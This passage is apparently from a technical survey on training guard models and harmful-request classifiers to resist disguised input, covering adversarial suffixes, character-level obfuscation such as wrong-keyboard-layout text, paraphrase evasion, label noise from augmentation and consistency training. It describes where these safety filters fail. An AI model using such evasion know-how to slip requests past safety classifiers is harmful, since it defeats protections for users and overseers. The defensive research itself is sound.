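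This is encouraging evidence that training on easily generated noise can help against more effective noise. However, Kim and colleagues do not report how their classifier performs against this attack without suffix training, so some of the improvement may come from its other training data. The attack also searched for suffixes that worked on the chat models, not on the classifier. An attacker who searched for suffixes that worked on both might do better.

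A second version of the classifier, trained on suffixes from a shortened form of the same search, blocked all of these attacks. But Kim and colleagues attached the training suffixes only to AdvBench requests, all of which are harmful, so the classifier may just have learned to label any request with such a suffix as harmful.

In all these tests, the original request appears word for word before the suffix. A classifier can succeed by ignoring the gibberish and reading the rest, which would not help it with a paraphrase. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their data covers only suffixes, and suggest adding noise elsewhere in the text.

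Training also helps classifiers handle smaller kinds of damage to the text. *Latent Undertow* (2026) describes retraining a probe, a simple classifier applied to a language model's internal activations, on random combinations of typos, capitalisation changes and altered punctuation. With the false-positive rate fixed at 1%, the retrained probe's true-positive rate ranged from 93.8% to 98.0% across the kinds of damage it had trained on.

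### A guard model trained on disguised text

The most detailed results for a guard model come from *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, which describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters for Russian and English. Of its 464,092 training examples, 52,493 (11.3%) are augmented. Most of these, 38,729, come from eight character-level transformations, including random capitals, inserted symbols, invisible characters and Russian text in Latin letters. Another imitates typing with the wrong keyboard layout, which turns "замок", the Russian word for "lock", into "pfvjr". The other 13,764 augmented examples are synthetic attacks and harmless rewrites paired with them.

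The developers tested the model on Russian requests, about 450 harmless and 345 harmful in each condition. Five of the eight alterations used in testing were also in the training data.

| Alteration | In training? | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Lower case | no | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| Capitals | no | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Random capitals | yes | 19.3% | 13.6% |
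| Inserted symbols | yes | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| Replaced symbols | yes | 12.7% | 12.2% |
| Latin letters | yes | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | yes | 26.2% | 12.5% |
| Informal rewriting | no | 10.7% | 30.7% |

The F1 score for harmful requests was 0.946 on the unaltered versions and 0.852 on the altered ones. Both figures may be somewhat optimistic because the developers used this test set to make development decisions.

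Training on text typed in the wrong keyboard layout clearly helps the model detect harmful requests typed that way. When the developers removed such text from the training data of an earlier version, the share of these requests it missed rose from 36% to 63%. What the model learns can also be very specific to the letter conversions used in training. At one stage, the training program converted a few letters differently from the test program, and the model missed 67.5% of the harmful requests. After the developers made the two programs agree and rebalanced the data, it missed 12.5%, though the two versions also differed in other ways.

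It is less clear whether the augmentation made the model more robust overall. In the same comparison, a Qwen3Guard model of equal size missed 14% of harmful requests in their original form and 21% after alteration, a rise of 7 points. HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 5% and 13%, a rise of 8 points. Its lead over Qwen3Guard was similar on the original and altered requests, so the lead may come from better training on Russian requests in general. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of augmentation.

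False positives are the main drawback. Rebalancing the altered data reduced the share of harmless requests flagged when typed in the wrong keyboard layout from 35.8% to 26.2%, but raised the share of harmful ones missed from 6.1% to 12.5%. The developers tried six more rounds of added data and one change of training objective, but none reduced both error rates on disguised text. They tested only one model size, so they could not tell whether the data or the model's size was the obstacle. The much larger Qwen3Guard-8B flagged 5% of the altered harmless requests and missed 15% of the harmful ones, while both rates were 13% for HiveTraceGuard-Pro.

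The model also flags too many harmless prompts. It flagged 35.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are innocent questions containing alarming words, while the median for the 35 guard models in the comparison was 10.0%. No version trained without the augmentation was tested on XSTest, so the augmentation may not be the cause.

Informal rewriting is the test alteration closest to a paraphrase. The model missed 30.7% of the harmful requests in this form, far more than in any other, and flagged twice as many harmless ones as it did without alteration. This result can't isolate the effect of augmentation on paraphrased evasion, because there is no comparison with the same model trained without altered copies. The rewrites were also fixed in advance, so nobody searched for the ones that best evaded the model. Still, the result fits the idea that training on damaged characters helps mainly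 with damaged characters. Developers who expect typos, disguised spelling or strings of gibberish have good reason to train on them, but that training may not stop someone who asks the same question in clear, correct sentences.

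## When augmentation teaches the classifier to ignore what matters

An augmentation program copies the original text's label onto the altered version. The label is still correct only if the edit left the words that determine it unchanged, and a single word can determine the label of a request for help. The table shows what such a program could produce from two harmful requests.

| Original request | What the edit did | Copy, still labelled "harmful" |
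|---|---|---|
| How can I pick the lock on my neighbour's door? | Deleted "neighbour's" | How can I pick the lock on my door? |
| How can I pick the lock on my neighbour's door? | Replaced "pick" with a synonym | How can I choose the lock on my neighbour's door? |
| How can I open my neighbour's door without her permission? | Lost a negation in translation | How can I open my neighbour's door with her permission? |

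None of the copies asks for help with a break-in. The one with "choose" is a question about buying hardware.

Programs do make such mistakes. In an example from *Data Augmentation in Natural Language Processing* (2021), EDA changed "oscar wilde play" to "academy award wilde play". The label stayed correct because the error did not change the opinion in the text. *An Empirical Survey of Data Augmentation for Limited Data Learning in NLP* (2021) notes that paraphrasing works well for general text classification but might change the label in subtler tasks, such as classifying bias. Telling a burglar's request from that of someone who has lost a key is at least as subtle, so paraphrasing might change the label there too.

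### Label noise with a direction

If an annotator mislabels 1% of a training set at random, the errors are spread across all kinds of text, and correct labels outnumber them nearly everywhere. Errors from an augmentation program are instead concentrated in texts that lack the word that determined the original label.

At the usual EDA settings, about 1% of all copies of the lock request lose "neighbour's" and nothing else. If a developer makes 4,000 copies of such requests, about 40 of them will read "How can I pick the lock on my door?" and be labelled "harmful". If the original data also contain ten genuine questions in those words, correctly labelled "harmless", then about 40 of the 50 examples of that text are labelled "harmful". A classifier that fits the data will give the text a score of about 0.8 and learn to ignore whose door it is, even though only 1% of the copies have false labels.

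The false labels are also probably mostly "harmful" labels on harmless text, which pushes the classifier towards false positives. A harmful request needs several details, such as a target, a method and a lack of permission, and losing any of them can make it harmless. Random edits rarely make a harmless request harmful, though deleting "not" from a question about preventing burglary can.

In *FlipDA*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) found a similar imbalance in an entailment task. Edits made supported claims unsupported more often than the reverse. In one example, EDA deleted "rabies" from a report of a rabies case in Newfoundland, but the edited report was still labelled as supporting the claim "A case of rabies was confirmed".

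They also measured how much damage the false labels did. They trained two pretrained models, ALBERT and DeBERTa, on 32 examples of the task, with and without EDA. Then they checked the copies by hand and either replaced the mislabelled ones with the originals or corrected their labels.

| Training data | ALBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 61.4% | 82.0% |
| EDA with copied labels | 58.3% | 77.4% |
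| EDA, mislabelled copies replaced with originals | 59.4% | 80.8% |
| EDA, wrong labels corrected | 61.1% | 83.4% |

Correcting the labels restored almost all of ALBERT's lost accuracy and raised DeBERTa's above its starting point. The edited sentences were the same as before, so most of the loss came from the false labels rather than the broken grammar. However, the training set was tiny, and Zhou and colleagues say their corrections involved subjective judgement.

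*SoftEDA* (2024) proposes a cheaper repair, which is to be less certain about every copy. It replaces the label $y$ of an edited text with

$$\hat{y} = (1-\alpha)\,y + \frac{\alpha}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of classes and $\alpha$ is between 0.1 and 0.3. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the share of words that EDA edits.) With two classes and $\alpha = 0.2$, a copy counts as 90% harmful instead of 100%. This may stop a classifier from becoming overconfident, but it treats a good copy and a bad one alike. The question about the asker's own door still enters the training set as 90% harmful, when the correct figure is zero.

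Accuracy on an ordinary test set can hide this problem. *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (2023) points out that EDA's random swaps and deletions improved performance more than its synonym replacement and insertion, even though they are less likely to preserve the correct label. An ordinary test set contains few pairs of texts that differ only in the word that determines the label, so a classifier can become more accurate overall while getting worse at telling the texts in such pairs apart.

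### Too sensitive and too invariant

A classifier is too sensitive if its verdict changes when the meaning stays the same, and too invariant if its verdict stays the same when the meaning changes. "Meaning" here covers only what decides the label, which *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) distinguishes from everything else a sentence says.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define both failures for small changes. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's verdict on an input $x$ that it gets right, $\mathcal{O}(x)$ the label that people would give it, and $x^*$ a slightly altered version. The classifier is too sensitive if

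$$f(x^*) \neq f(x) \quad\text{although}\quad \mathcal{O}(x^*) = \mathcal{O}(x)$$

and too invariant if

$$f(x^*) = f(x) \quad\text{although}\quad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x).$$

One classifier can have both faults, as the crude lock classifier does.

They argue that training a classifier to ignore changes in wording can also make it ignore changes in meaning. Suppose a developer measures the distance between two requests by the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. "How can I pick the lock on my neighbour's door?" is one edit away from the harmless "How can I pick the lock on my own door?" but eight edits away from its paraphrase, "How do I open my neighbour's door without the key?" If the developer trains the classifier to give the same verdict to everything within eight edits, the harmless request gets the same verdict as the paraphrase.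 Any limit low enough to exclude the harmless request also excludes the paraphrase.

The conflict disappears only with a distance $d$ that puts every text with the same label closer than any text with a different one:

$$d(x, x_1) < d(x, x_2) \quad\text{whenever}\quad \mathcal{O}(x_1) = \mathcal{O}(x) \text{ and } \mathcal{O}(x_2) \neq \mathcal{O}(x)$$

Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure that matches the true labels is as hard as the classification task itself. With such a measure, a program could classify every new text correctly by giving it the label of the nearest labelled example. This matters for augmentation because developers often keep a copy if its similarity to the original exceeds some cut-off, and a similarity score that reliably identified which copies keep the original's label would be a perfect classifier.

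They tested the argument on handwritten digits. One published classifier had been proven to keep its correct label on at least 87% of test images under any pixel change within a set limit. The researchers altered 100 digits within that limit to resemble other digits, then asked people to label them. The classifier kept the original label for 96% of the altered images, but its labels matched people's for only 63%. For 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, the labels matched 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but some of the changes it covered turned one digit into another.

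On a set of alterations that had changed people's answers, an undefended classifier agreed with people 80% of the time, while five defended ones agreed only 27% to 58% of the time. Classifiers trained to ignore changes up to a certain size also ignored larger changes that altered the digit, but they gained little protection against larger changes that left the digit the same.

None of this lowers accuracy on ordinary test images, because a classifier that is far too invariant can still fit its data if no two examples with different labels lie close together. Publicly available safety datasets also seem to mostly lack such close pairs. If the words in a prompt often predict its label, as Wu and Wei found, the data must contain few pairs of harmful and harmless requests that share most of their words.

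### Synonyms and antonyms

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, looked for the same trade-off in text. They used MNLI, an entailment dataset, and QQP, a dataset of question pairs for duplicate detection. To measure excess sensitivity, they used a synonym attack, which looked for replacements that changed the model's prediction. To measure excess invariance, they used an antonym attack, which replaced one word with its opposite and succeeded if the prediction stayed the same.

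SAFER, one of the training methods they tested, closely resembles augmentation because it replaces words with random synonyms in each round of training. Another method, A2T, trains on synonym replacements generated by an attack. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against BERT.

| Training | MNLI, synonyms | MNLI, antonyms | QQP, synonyms | QQP, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
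| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |

SAFER made the synonym attack much less successful but the antonym attack somewhat more successful. With RoBERTa on MNLI, the antonym attack's success rate rose by more, from 55.9% to 67.2%. Accuracy on unaltered text changed by less than two points in all these cases, so a developer who checked only accuracy and synonym attacks would have thought the model had improved.

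A2T gave less protection against synonyms but did not make BERT more invariant on either task. For RoBERTa, the antonym attack's success rate rose by only one or two points. These results come from single runs, but they suggest that a model can gain some resistance to synonym swaps with little or no increase in wrong invariance.

The antonym figures also overstate the number of real errors, because Chen and colleagues assumed that swapping a word for its antonym changes the correct label. They give an example where it does not. Changing the weather from great to bad in the first half of a sentence does not matter if the sentence goes on to say "we should go out and have fun," because it still supports "we should have some outdoor activities." The comparison between training methods is more reliable than the rates, because every method was tested against the same kind of attack.

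The trade-off also depends on the kind of edit. When the researchers added or removed "not" instead of using antonyms, the trade-off appeared on QQP but not clearly on MNLI. They also tried a set of toxic online comments, the closest of their tasks to harmful requests, but dropped it because the attack that added toxic words succeeded almost every time, which left no trade-off to measure.

### When the trade-off is forced

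If one of the edits changes the correct label but training requires the same verdict for every version, a classifier that meets this requirement must misjudge either the request about the neighbour's door or the one about the asker's own. A larger model or a longer training run cannot fix this, because the contradiction is in the training data.

If every edit used for augmentation preserves the label, a perfect classifier would ignore all of them and still respond to a change that matters, such as replacing "neighbour's" with "own". A rise in wrong invariance, where the classifier ignores changes that matter, therefore suggests that the list includes edits that change the label or that the classifier has generalised too broadly from a good list.

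SAFER's rise may partly come from a bad synonym list. Chen and colleagues took the synonyms from GloVe, a collection of word vectors that places words close together if they occur in similar contexts, as opposites often do. They also mention that a correct synonym can be wrong for the sentence, as when "the whole race of human kind" becomes "the whole competition of human kind".

Choosing better edits helps, at least with images. Tramèr and colleagues combined the usual training against pixel changes with slight rotations and shifts of the training digits, which don't change what digit a person sees. The resulting classifiers agreed with people more often on the altered digits. Those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended classifier, so the rotations and shifts did not fully make up for the harm done by the pixel training.

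For the lock request, a better program would preserve the fact that the door belongs to someone else but could change the word "neighbour's", since "the couple next door" conveys the same fact. A program that edits words at random cannot make that distinction. A language model might, if the developer tells it which fact to keep.

*Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* describes an early step in this direction, a version of BERT that uses the label when filling a gap in a sentence. Given the label "harmful" and the phrase "my ___ door", such a model might fill the gap with "landlord's" rather than "own", but only if it has already learned what separates the two labels.

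### A filter that removes the useful examples

Another way to keep false labels out is to produce many copies and discard the bad ones. People rejected many of the attackers' word replacements in the ratings by Hauser and colleagues, so some check of this kind is necessary. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a careful version in *INSEP*. They aim to protect chat models with public weights against abliteration, an attack that edits the weights so that the model stops refusing. The training needs a varied collection of harmful prompts.

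The collection started with 1,627 prompts from three public datasets. The language model Qwen2.5-7B wrote three paraphrases of each, and round-trip translation through Chinese, Arabic and Japanese produced more versions. A version was added only if a Qwen2.5-7B judge found it equivalent to the original and Llama Guard 3 8B classified it as unsafe. The collection grew to 5,056 prompts. If each language supplied one version of every prompt, there were 9,762 candidates and about a third were kept. The totals do not distinguish candidates that failed a check from those removed as duplicates.

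Both checks reduce label noise. The judge should reject the copy with "choose", and Llama Guard should reject a version that has lost its harmful purpose. But the Llama Guard check also discards every harmful rewording that Llama Guard misses. If a developer used this filter on augmented data for a harmful-request classifier, it would remove the examples most useful for training the classifier.

Bassani and Sanchez tested Llama Guard 3 8B on 100 veiled harmful prompts, and it missed 32. This filter would keep only the 68 that the guard already flags. Retraining the guard on those 68 would teach it little about the kinds of prompts it misses. Testing it on them would be worse, because the filter guarantees a score of 100%.

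The guard's false positives cause the opposite problem. If the guard flags every question about picking locks, it will approve the copy about the asker's own door as "still unsafe". Only the equivalence judge could then reject the mislabeled copy. A new classifier trained on the filtered data will therefore tend to inherit both the guard's false positives and its false negatives.

This matters less for INSEP, because it trains chat models to keep refusing, and plainly harmful prompts suit that purpose. However, the added prompts made little difference in a direct comparison on Llama 3.2 1B. Under one method of choosing training examples, a combined score for safety, helpfulness and general knowledge was 0.700 with the added prompts and 0.698 without them. Under another, it was 0.689 with them and 0.694 without. A broader search over settings and models did favour the larger collection.

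A classifier developer could use the same two checks to find training examples. If the judge labels a rewording equivalent and the guard labels it safe, either the judge is wrong or the rewording has evaded the guard. People could review just these cases, correct the judge's mistakes and add the evasions to the training data. The amount of work depends on how often the judge is right.

### Adding near-twins with the opposite label

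When an edit changes the correct label, a developer can keep the edited example and relabel it instead of discarding it. Researchers call the result counterfactually augmented data. If the training set labels the question about the neighbour's door "harmful" and the one about the asker's own door "harmless", a classifier that ignores the difference must get one of them wrong.

Copies edited to change the label can teach a model more than copies that keep it. Zhou and colleagues wrote one copy of each kind by hand for every training example in five language tasks, with 32 examples per task. Copies that changed the label raised accuracy from 68% to 76% and from 82% to 91% on two entailment tasks, and from 79% to 86% on a task about what a pronoun refers to. Copies that kept the label changed these results by at most one point. On the other two tasks, neither kind made much difference. Schwarz's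 success with training on matched pairs of requests is consistent with this.

Chen and colleagues combined both kinds of edit in one training method. For each text $x$, they made a version $x_s$ with synonyms and a version $x_a$ with an antonym, and added this penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\max\big(0,\; d(x, x_s) + m - d(x, x_a)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts, and $m$ is a fixed margin. The penalty disappears only when the antonym version is at least $m$ further from the original than the synonym version is. On MNLI, training with this penalty cut the antonym attack's success rate against BERT from 57.5% to 34.3% and the synonym attack's from 36.6% to 25.7%, though SAFER had cut the synonym attack's rate to 10.6%. The antonyms in training and testing came from the same dictionary, so the result may not extend to other ways of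 reversing a sentence's meaning.

### Mixed results on hate speech

Hate speech detection is closer to the problem of harmful requests, because alarming words are common in innocent posts. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) trained hate speech and sexism classifiers with and without human-written counterfactuals. They tested the classifiers on tweets that mention gender or identity, and on HateCheck, a set of short test cases designed to expose errors. The table gives the change in BERT's results from training without counterfactuals to training with them.

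| Task | Test | Harmless posts flagged | Harmful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Tweets | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
| Hate speech | HateCheck | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |
| Sexism | Tweets | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
| Sexism | HateCheck | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% |

The classifiers missed fewer harmful posts in all four tests, but flagged more harmless ones in three. A word-based classifier flagged more harmless posts in all four. The classifiers were not compared at the same false-positive rate, so part of the improvement may be only a shift in the scores. Such a shift seems to explain the whole improvement for sexism on HateCheck, where false positives rose by 17 points and misses fell by 16.

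The likely cause is that many of the counterfactuals changed words that name a group of people. If removing "women" regularly turns a sexist post into a harmless one, the classifier learns to treat "women" as a sign of sexism. The lock example carries the same risk. If every harmless counterfactual leaves out the neighbour, the classifier may go from ignoring the word to being too sensitive to it, and start to flag "My neighbour's door is stuck. How can I help her open it?"

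The one clear success, hate speech on HateCheck, fits this explanation. About 55% of the hate speech counterfactuals changed words that express feeling, and the retrained classifier correctly labelled sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" as not hateful. Mixing different kinds of counterfactual also reduced false positives for hate speech without lowering the F1 score. For harmful requests, some twins should therefore keep the neighbour and change something else, such as permission or purpose.

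Writing such twins by hand is expensive. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) asked three language models to write them and, as in a fully automatic process, assumed that each edit had reversed the label. They then checked 300 edits for each task and found that the label had not changed in 57% of the sexism examples and 70% of the hate speech examples. ChatGPT did best, with failure rates of 14% and 42%. Another model, Flan-T5, changed "more" to "less" in "Men are more willing to take risks than women", which is just as sexist.

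These errors are the reverse of EDA's. A failed counterfactual of a harmful request is still harmful but is labeled "harmless", so training on it teaches the classifier to let attacks through. ChatGPT's edits were still useful. Classifiers trained on them did almost as well on new datasets as those trained on human edits, and for sexism a mixture of human and machine edits did best. Models available in 2026 would probably fail less often than ChatGPT did, but checking the new labels still takes little effort compared with the damage from false ones.

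### Testing for lost distinctions

Over-refusal tests such as XSTest, which includes harmless questions about killing Python processes, can reveal part of this damage. If augmentation has taught a classifier to react to "kill" regardless of what follows, it should flag more of these questions than it did before. A developer can check this with little effort by running the test before and after augmentation.

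A good XSTest score means little unless the classifier still catches harmful requests at the same threshold. XSTest also concentrates on alarming words in innocent contexts. A classifier may learn that killing a computer process is harmless and still confuse a request about opening a neighbour's door with one about opening the asker's own. It should therefore also be tested on pairs of requests that differ only in the detail that makes one of them harmful.

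Direct before-and-after evidence is scarce. Brugere and colleagues used OR-Bench, another over-refusal test, in their comparison of training collections. When paraphrases and translations were added, the protected chat model's refusal rate on harmless prompts fell from 10.6% to 10.1% under one method of choosing examples and rose from 10.0% to 11.8% under the other. This suggests that carefully filtered copies do no consistent harm, though the test measured a chat model's refusals, not a classifier's flags.

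### Changing the policy instead of the request

The correct label depends on the rules as well as the request. If a company forbids its chatbot to explain lock picking even to homeowners, the question about the asker's own door breaks the rules. A guard model that receives its rules as a written policy, as Llama Guard does, should then change its label for that question.

Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, found that existing guard models adapt poorly to new policies. They tested several on FinancialRisk, a set of requests with a financial-services policy that differs from those the models were trained on. Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 score of 0.65, while Llama 3.1 8B, a general chat model given the same written policy, scored 0.81. Training as a guard seems to have made Llama Guard less responsive to the policy, which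 is another way a classifier can learn to ignore something that matters.

Their remedy, Augmented Policy Training (APT), leaves the request unchanged and edits the policy in two ways:

- Category deletion removes between one and five categories at random. If the request is harmful, at least one category that it violates stays in the policy, so the verdict remains "unsafe".
- Guideline editing uses a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to rewrite or add a rule so that a request that was safe becomes a violation. The label changes to "unsafe". In one example, a question about whether people may eat any animal became unsafe under a new category on the ethical treatment of animals.

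Unlike Llama Guard's original training, APT never relabels an unsafe example as safe. Liu and colleagues did not rewrite rules so that harmful requests would count as safe, because such a request may violate several rules at once, so the new label would often be wrong.

Each of the 24,096 training examples received one edit. For 7,752 of them, the edit was guideline editing. Small models were trained on the originals and the edited versions. The table gives Llama 3.2 1B's results on FinancialRisk, whose policy was not in the training data.

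| Training | Harmful requests caught | Flags that were correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 55% | 99% | 0.71 |
| With plain duplicates | 51% | 99% | 0.67 |
| With category deletion | 64% | 98% | 0.77 |
| With guideline editing | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| With both (APT) | 78% | 90% | 0.83 |

The duplicates rule out extra training as the explanation. Guideline editing on its own made the model flag far too many requests, probably because it only changed labels from safe to unsafe. A model can fit such data by flagging requests whenever the policy contains an unfamiliar rule. Category deletion added examples in which the policy changed but safe requests stayed safe, and combining the two methods worked much better than using either alone.

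The gain came with more false alarms, which the F1 score only partly reflects. For every 100 harmful requests in the test, APT caught 23 more than ordinary training but raised about nine false alarms instead of fewer than one. Liu and colleagues did not compare the models at the same false-positive rate. A task in which the model had to name the violated category provides better evidence that it uses the policy. Its F1 score on that task rose from 0.02 to 0.39, which it could not have achieved just by flagging more requests.

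Results were weaker for a second model, Gemma 2 2B. On FinancialRisk, its F1 score was 0.81 before any guard training, 0.75 after ordinary training and 0.80 after APT, so APT recovered most of the loss but did not improve on the original score. On Do-Not-Answer, a collection of harmful prompts whose policy partly overlaps with the training policy, Gemma caught 64% after ordinary training and 57% after APT.

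On two further sets with unfamiliar policies, Llama 3.2 1B caught more prompts after APT than after ordinary training. It caught 99% rather than 94% on a medical set, and 77% rather than 60% on a set based on regulations and company policies. Both sets contain only harmful prompts, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

APT addresses changes in the rules, which an attacker cannot normally make. It never rewords a request, and Liu and colleagues did not study deliberate evasion of the classifier. The closest equivalent for paraphrase would give each training request several very different rewordings with the same label and several nearly identical requests with the opposite label. A classifier then couldn't fit the data by memorising the original words or by ignoring the words that matter.

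## Training guard models to score paraphrases alike

Consistency training penalises a classifier for scoring two versions of the same request differently. Training on labelled copies teaches it which label each text should get, but doesn't use the fact that two texts are versions of the same request.

### A shared target instead of a copied label

Suppose a guard model gives "How can I pick the lock on my neighbour's door?" a harm score of 0.9 and "How do I open my neighbour's door without the key?" a score of 0.3. With augmentation, the developer labels both requests "harmful", and training pushes both scores towards 1. Consistency training instead pushes both scores towards a shared target derived from the model's own scores, such as their average of 0.6. The developer can therefore use unlabelled text, as Xie and colleagues did with film reviews.

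Training a guard model to score paraphrases alike doesn't involve copying labels, but a bad paraphrase still does damage. If the paraphraser makes a harmful request harmless by dropping the word "neighbour's", training pulls the two scores together and teaches the model to ignore a difference that matters. The loss also can't correct an error that all the versions share, because if the model misses every wording of a harmful request, its scores already agree and the penalty is close to zero.

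Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, compared the two methods directly in reward models, which score the quality of a chatbot's answers. Let $R(x,y)$ be the model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $s$ the human rating and $\tilde{y}$ a paraphrase of the answer. Training on labelled copies minimises

$$(R(x,y)-s)^2 + (R(x,\tilde{y})-s)^2$$

while their consistency version minimises

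$$(R(x,y)-s)^2 + \alpha\,(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde{y}))^2$$

with $\alpha = 10$. This version still uses the human rating, but only for the original answer. The test was to pick the better of two answers, before and after 28 kinds of alteration, of which paraphrase was one.

| Test | Training | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, altered | Drop | Drop, paraphrases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult conversations | Ordinary | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 | 6.6 |
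| Difficult conversations | Labelled copies | 67.5% | 54.6% | 12.9 | 6.8 |
| Difficult conversations | Consistency | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 | 6.4 |
| Safety | Ordinary | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| Safety | Labelled copies | 79.8% | 72.6% | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| Safety | Consistency | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |

On difficult conversations, the consistency penalty gave the best accuracy on altered text. On safety questions, both methods reduced the drop in accuracy from original to altered text, but they also made the model less accurate on the originals and on altered texts other than paraphrases. Judging from the drops, accuracy on paraphrased safety questions was roughly 73% with ordinary training, 77% with labelled copies and 75% with the consistency penalty. Wu and colleagues point out that their training data had no explicit safety examples, which may explain the weaker results on safety questions.

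### How Pinneri and Louizos train a guard model

Pinneri and Louizos train guard models to score paraphrases alike without using any labels. Each score is the model's estimated probability that a text is safe. One guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

The procedure has five steps.

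1. Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, answers prompts from ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection for hate speech detection.
2. The same model writes several paraphrases of each answer, with instructions to keep the meaning and tone.
3. The same model then judges whether each paraphrase means the same as the original, and the program discards those that fail.
4. The guard model scores every version, and the program selects sets for training, partly by how much their scores vary.
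5. The program calculates one target $\hat{p}$ for each set and trains the guard model to bring every score $p_i$ closer to it.

For a set of $n$ versions, the loss is the average distance from the target:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|$$

The training adjusts only a small set of added weights and makes four passes through the data.

The judge in step 3 is a weak point. Pinneri and Louizos tested it on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. If a rating of 4 or more counts as equivalent, 64% of the pairs the judge accepted were equivalent, and it accepted 57% of all the equivalent pairs. Its precision exceeded 90% only when the program required at least 98% confidence, and it then accepted 6.5% of the equivalent pairs.

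The 64% figure may be too low for the actual training data. Only about a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent, whereas most attempted paraphrases should be. If 80% of the paraphrases were good and the judge made errors at the same rates, about 96% of those it accepted would be good. But the judge could make more errors on the training data, because a failed paraphrase probably looks more like its original than many of the test pairs did, and a model may fail to detect its own mistakes.

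### One set of scores, three targets

Suppose a guard model rates the safety of five versions of a text at 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.85 and 0.95. The first three count as unsafe and the last two as safe.

The mean of the five scores is 0.51, which is just over the threshold because of the two high scores, so training towards it would teach the model to pass all five versions. The median is 0.30, and training towards that would teach the model to flag them all.

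Pinneri and Louizos propose a third target, which depends on whether the scores have a long tail in one direction. The program first converts each score to log-odds, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This gives −1.39, −1.10, −0.85, 1.73 and 2.94. It then measures the skew from the quartiles:

$$\frac{Q_3 + Q_1 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1} = \frac{1.73 - 1.10 + 1.70}{1.73 + 1.10} \approx 0.82$$

A clearly positive skew means that the model scores a few versions as much safer than the rest. The rule then sets the target at the 25th percentile, here −1.10, which corresponds to a score of 0.25. It uses the 75th percentile when the skew is negative and the 40th when the set is roughly symmetric.

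Training towards any of the three targets would eliminate the disagreement if it succeeded completely, so the label flip rate cannot be used to tell which target is right. Training towards the mean often gave the lowest flip rates, but Pinneri and Louizos found that it consistently pushed scores towards "safe", and some models no longer rated any text confidently unsafe. Low flip rates are compatible with this bias, because a model that labels every text safe gives all paraphrases the same label.

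On BeaverTails, a collection of chatbot answers with human safety labels, training towards the mean lowered accuracy by 0.7% for the larger models and 1.3% for the smaller ones, relative to their accuracy before training. Training towards the skew-aware target raised it by 2.8% and 2.4%. Training towards the median also lowered accuracy, so a few extreme scores pulling up the mean can't fully explain the drop.

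Pinneri and Louizos's rule usually sets the target within the larger group of scores, although they call it conservative. With scores of 0.05, 0.15, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, the skew is negative and the target is 0.75. If the text is harmful, the two low scores are correct, but the rule trains the model to pass all five versions. This is a serious weakness for defence against evasion, where a guard model may detect the bluntest wording and miss most of the others.

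### What happened to the flip rates

Llama Guard 3 8B's average flip rate fell from 44.53% to 24.66% after training with the skew-aware target. The table shows the average for all six models before and after this training, as well as separate flip rates for texts that the model rated unsafe (a score below 0.5) and safe (0.5 or more).

| Guard model | Average flip rate | Flips, rated unsafe | Flips, rated safe | BeaverTails accuracy |
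|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
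| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

The average is a poor summary because it gives equal weight to three groups of texts, regardless of their size: those scoring 0.25 or less, those in between, and those scoring 0.75 or more. Before training, Llama Guard 3 8B had flip rates of 50.00%, 83.33% and 0.25% in these groups, which average 44.53%. After training, the rates were 22.22%, 60.75% and 0.56%. These average 27.8%, but the published average is 24.66%.

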